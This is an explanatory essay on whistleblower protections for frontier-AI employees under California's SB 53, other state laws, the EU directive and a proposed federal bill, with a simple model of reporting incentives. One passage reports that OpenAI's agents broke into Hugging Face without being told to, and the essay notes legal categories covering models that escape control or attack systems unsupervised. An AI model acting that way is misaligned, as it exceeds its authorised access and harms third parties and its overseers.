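*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make the industry more transparent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, followed the report and has been in force since January 2026.

SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with extra duties for those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to pass the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI as also passing the revenue threshold. Developers often don't publish how much computing they use, so the law may well cover others too.

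Any employee of these companies is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee can report a misleading safety claim to the authorities as a legal violation.

Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report dangers that break no law. Most safety staff probably qualify. LawAI thinks a court could extend the definition to everyone who works on information security, or restrict it to a few members of the safety team. The definition excludes contractors, although developers use them for safety testing. Early drafts of the law included them, according to San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion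 of Whistleblower Protections*.

The danger must also be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count.

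OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, so the incident was of a kind the law covers. But an evaluator who had predicted it and expected a few million dollars of damage would not have qualified for legal protection, because the threshold requires reasonable grounds to expect something much worse. Safety researchers often work with probabilities, and LawAI fears that a threshold so hard to calculate will deter people from reporting at all.

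### Where a Californian report goes

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, developers must update the person who reported every month and give officers and directors a summary at least every quarter, leaving out any director the employee has accused. The monthly updates directly address the concern that reporting is futile, since the employee can see whether anyone is investigating and go to the authorities if nobody is.

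Anonymity gives limited protection, because the law doesn't forbid companies to look for the person who reported. If only three people saw a test result, a manager who guesses which of them reported it has a one in three chance of being right. LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel if she reports in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismissed her.

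Under SB 53, a covered employee can report outside the company to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. The law doesn't protect disclosures to the public, even in an emergency, and it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. Korbak said that OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR. Even if he is right, the law's protection for covered employees may not apply.

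It is also unclear whether the Attorney General can act if no law has been broken. Ganz and Koch are more optimistic in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, because the Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert and because companies tend to improve their reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. One expert may be enough to read the reports, but probably not to check several developers' evaluations.

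An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This helps employees in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the employer gives another reason for a dismissal. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff.

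For employees with unvested shares, such an order could be worth more than the final judgment. The researcher in the earlier example has about $208,000 in shares vesting each month. If the order kept her in her job during a two-year case, she would receive about $5 million in shares that she would otherwise have to recover as damages.

The Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on lawsuits by employees.

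### New York, Illinois and Europe

Other laws set a lower threshold than SB 53 but are less specific to AI. New York protects employees, former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Danger to a single person can be enough. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025.

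These are general employment laws, so a safety researcher in San Francisco can't normally use them. They could matter more as states pass their own AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The existing protection will then cover staff in New York who report breaches of the Act.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI points out that protecting relatives would be valuable around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Staff can choose between internal and external channels, and the recipient must normally respond within three months. The directive also protects people who go to the press if nobody takes appropriate action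 or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

The directive covers only breaches of law, but this limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to investigate a danger can itself be a breach. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions and learn what has happened to their report, so the tool raises p as well as lowering r.

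An employee in California could also use the tool, but European employment law probably would not protect her if her employer dismissed her. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but they can rely on Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers reports of dangers to health and safety even when the employer has broken no rule.

### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a national rule closer to New York's. Federal law already uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard for government employees, but most AI staff work for private companies.

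The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue if the department did not act. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and the bill would stop companies from making staff sign away these rights, as whistleblowers said OpenAI had done.

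The bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent.

A broader House proposal, the Great American AI Act, could change the position in the states. Published as a draft in June 2026, it includes whistleblower protections and would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would move to the federal level. The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills, and Jay Obernolte, the other sponsor, hoped to recombine them for a vote in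 December. If Congress displaced SB 53 without matching its anonymous channel and monthly updates, staff could gain a better right to sue but have less reason to expect a response when they report a concern.

| Rule | Dangers that break no law | Cost of reporting | Chance of being heard | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic ones only, and only for covered employees | Lower | Higher inside large developers; uncertain at the Attorney General | None |
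| New York and Illinois employment law | Yes, if substantial and specific | Lower | Little change | None |
| EU directive and AI Office tool | No, but the AI Act makes some failures to manage danger illegal | Lower in the EU | Higher | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, if substantial and specific | Lower | Little change | None |

Whistleblowers still face personal risks under these rules. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on her employer typically has 60 days to find another sponsor after losing her job, and a lawsuit takes much longer. Beri and Baker suggest a special visa for AI whistleblowers, which could matter more to her than back pay.

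### What the companies promise

In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy, published in October 2024, describes an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may go to the authorities. Publishing such a policy helps because staff can quote it and outsiders can see what is missing. But OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers under rules on sensitive information, and a promise not to retaliate protects staff less if the company decides which conversations count as raising concerns.

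Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its exit agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October it committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, that any future non-disparagement clause would leave staff free to raise safety concerns publicly and to disclose that the clause existed. The policy also gave staff an anonymous way to report that the company was breaking its own rules. This is useful because many safety commitments are not legal requirements, but employees can hold the company only to rules it has not dropped.

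Google's general code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff, and Meta has a company-wide code. Both prohibit retaliation and tell staff how to report misconduct. These rules were written for problems such as fraud and harassment, so they are less clear about what an evaluator should do if a model is legal, complies with company policy and still seems too dangerous to release.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages companies to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against those who tell the authorities about serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Grassley's office, describes an allegation that Meta dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they had cooperated with a Senate inquiry. The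 allegation is unproven, and the whistleblowers had raised concerns about children's safety rather than frontier models, but evaluators at Meta still have good reason to take it seriously.

A developer's promise not to retaliate mainly lowers the risk staff see in reporting a concern, and only as far as they believe the promise. Employees who have seen the company protect an unpopular critic have more reason to believe it than those who have only read the policy. A developer can more easily raise staff's expectation that reporting will lead to change, for example by publishing how many reports it received each year and how many led to a change.

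### Does protection rely on people who already want to report?

The laws above protect people without paying them, so they seem to depend on staff who want the danger dealt with. The next table illustrates this by applying the formula to a concerned employee and an indifferent one. Retaliation would cost either of them $1 million and has a 40 per cent chance of happening, for an expected loss of $400,000. A report has a 20 per cent chance of getting the danger dealt with, which is worth $1 million to the concerned employee and nothing to the indifferent one. Each figure in the table is the expected gain or loss from reporting.

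| Change | Concerned employee | Indifferent employee |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$200,000 | −$400,000 |
| Protection cuts the chance of retaliation to 10% | +$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| A better channel raises the chance of action to 50% | +$100,000 | −$400,000 |
| Expected reward of $450,000 | +$250,000 | +$50,000 |

Either protection or a better channel is enough to persuade a concerned employee to report. An indifferent employee will report only for a reward, because even perfect protection would only reduce her expected loss from reporting to zero.

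However, protection from dismissal can itself be a reward for reporting. Suppose an employee who doesn't care about the danger has a 50 per cent chance of being dismissed for poor work, which would cost her $1 million. If reporting a danger made the company more cautious about dismissing her and cut that chance to 20 per cent, her expected gain would be $300,000. Some reports under a law that pays nothing will therefore come from people protecting their own jobs. Unfounded claims were a problem in Mechtenberg and colleagues' laboratory experiment on protection, and requiring reasonable cause screens out only some of them. Other employees may report to avoid taking the blame, as a few of the drug industry whistleblowers did.

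Existing law also rewards one kind of report, tips to the SEC about securities violations that lead to penalties of more than $1 million. Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company all have public shareholders. An evaluator who reported that one of them had misled investors about its safety tests might therefore earn a share of the penalty, but not for reporting a dangerous model that the company had described accurately.

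The claim that protection relies on willing staff is therefore mostly right, and SB 53 will provide a rough test of whether there are enough of them. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised annual figures on reports from covered employees. Well-supported reports from people with secure jobs and no prospect of a reward would be hard to explain with the narrow incentives account. A total of zero would be much harder to interpret, since staff may have seen no danger above the law's threshold, feared being identified, or doubted that the Attorney General could act.
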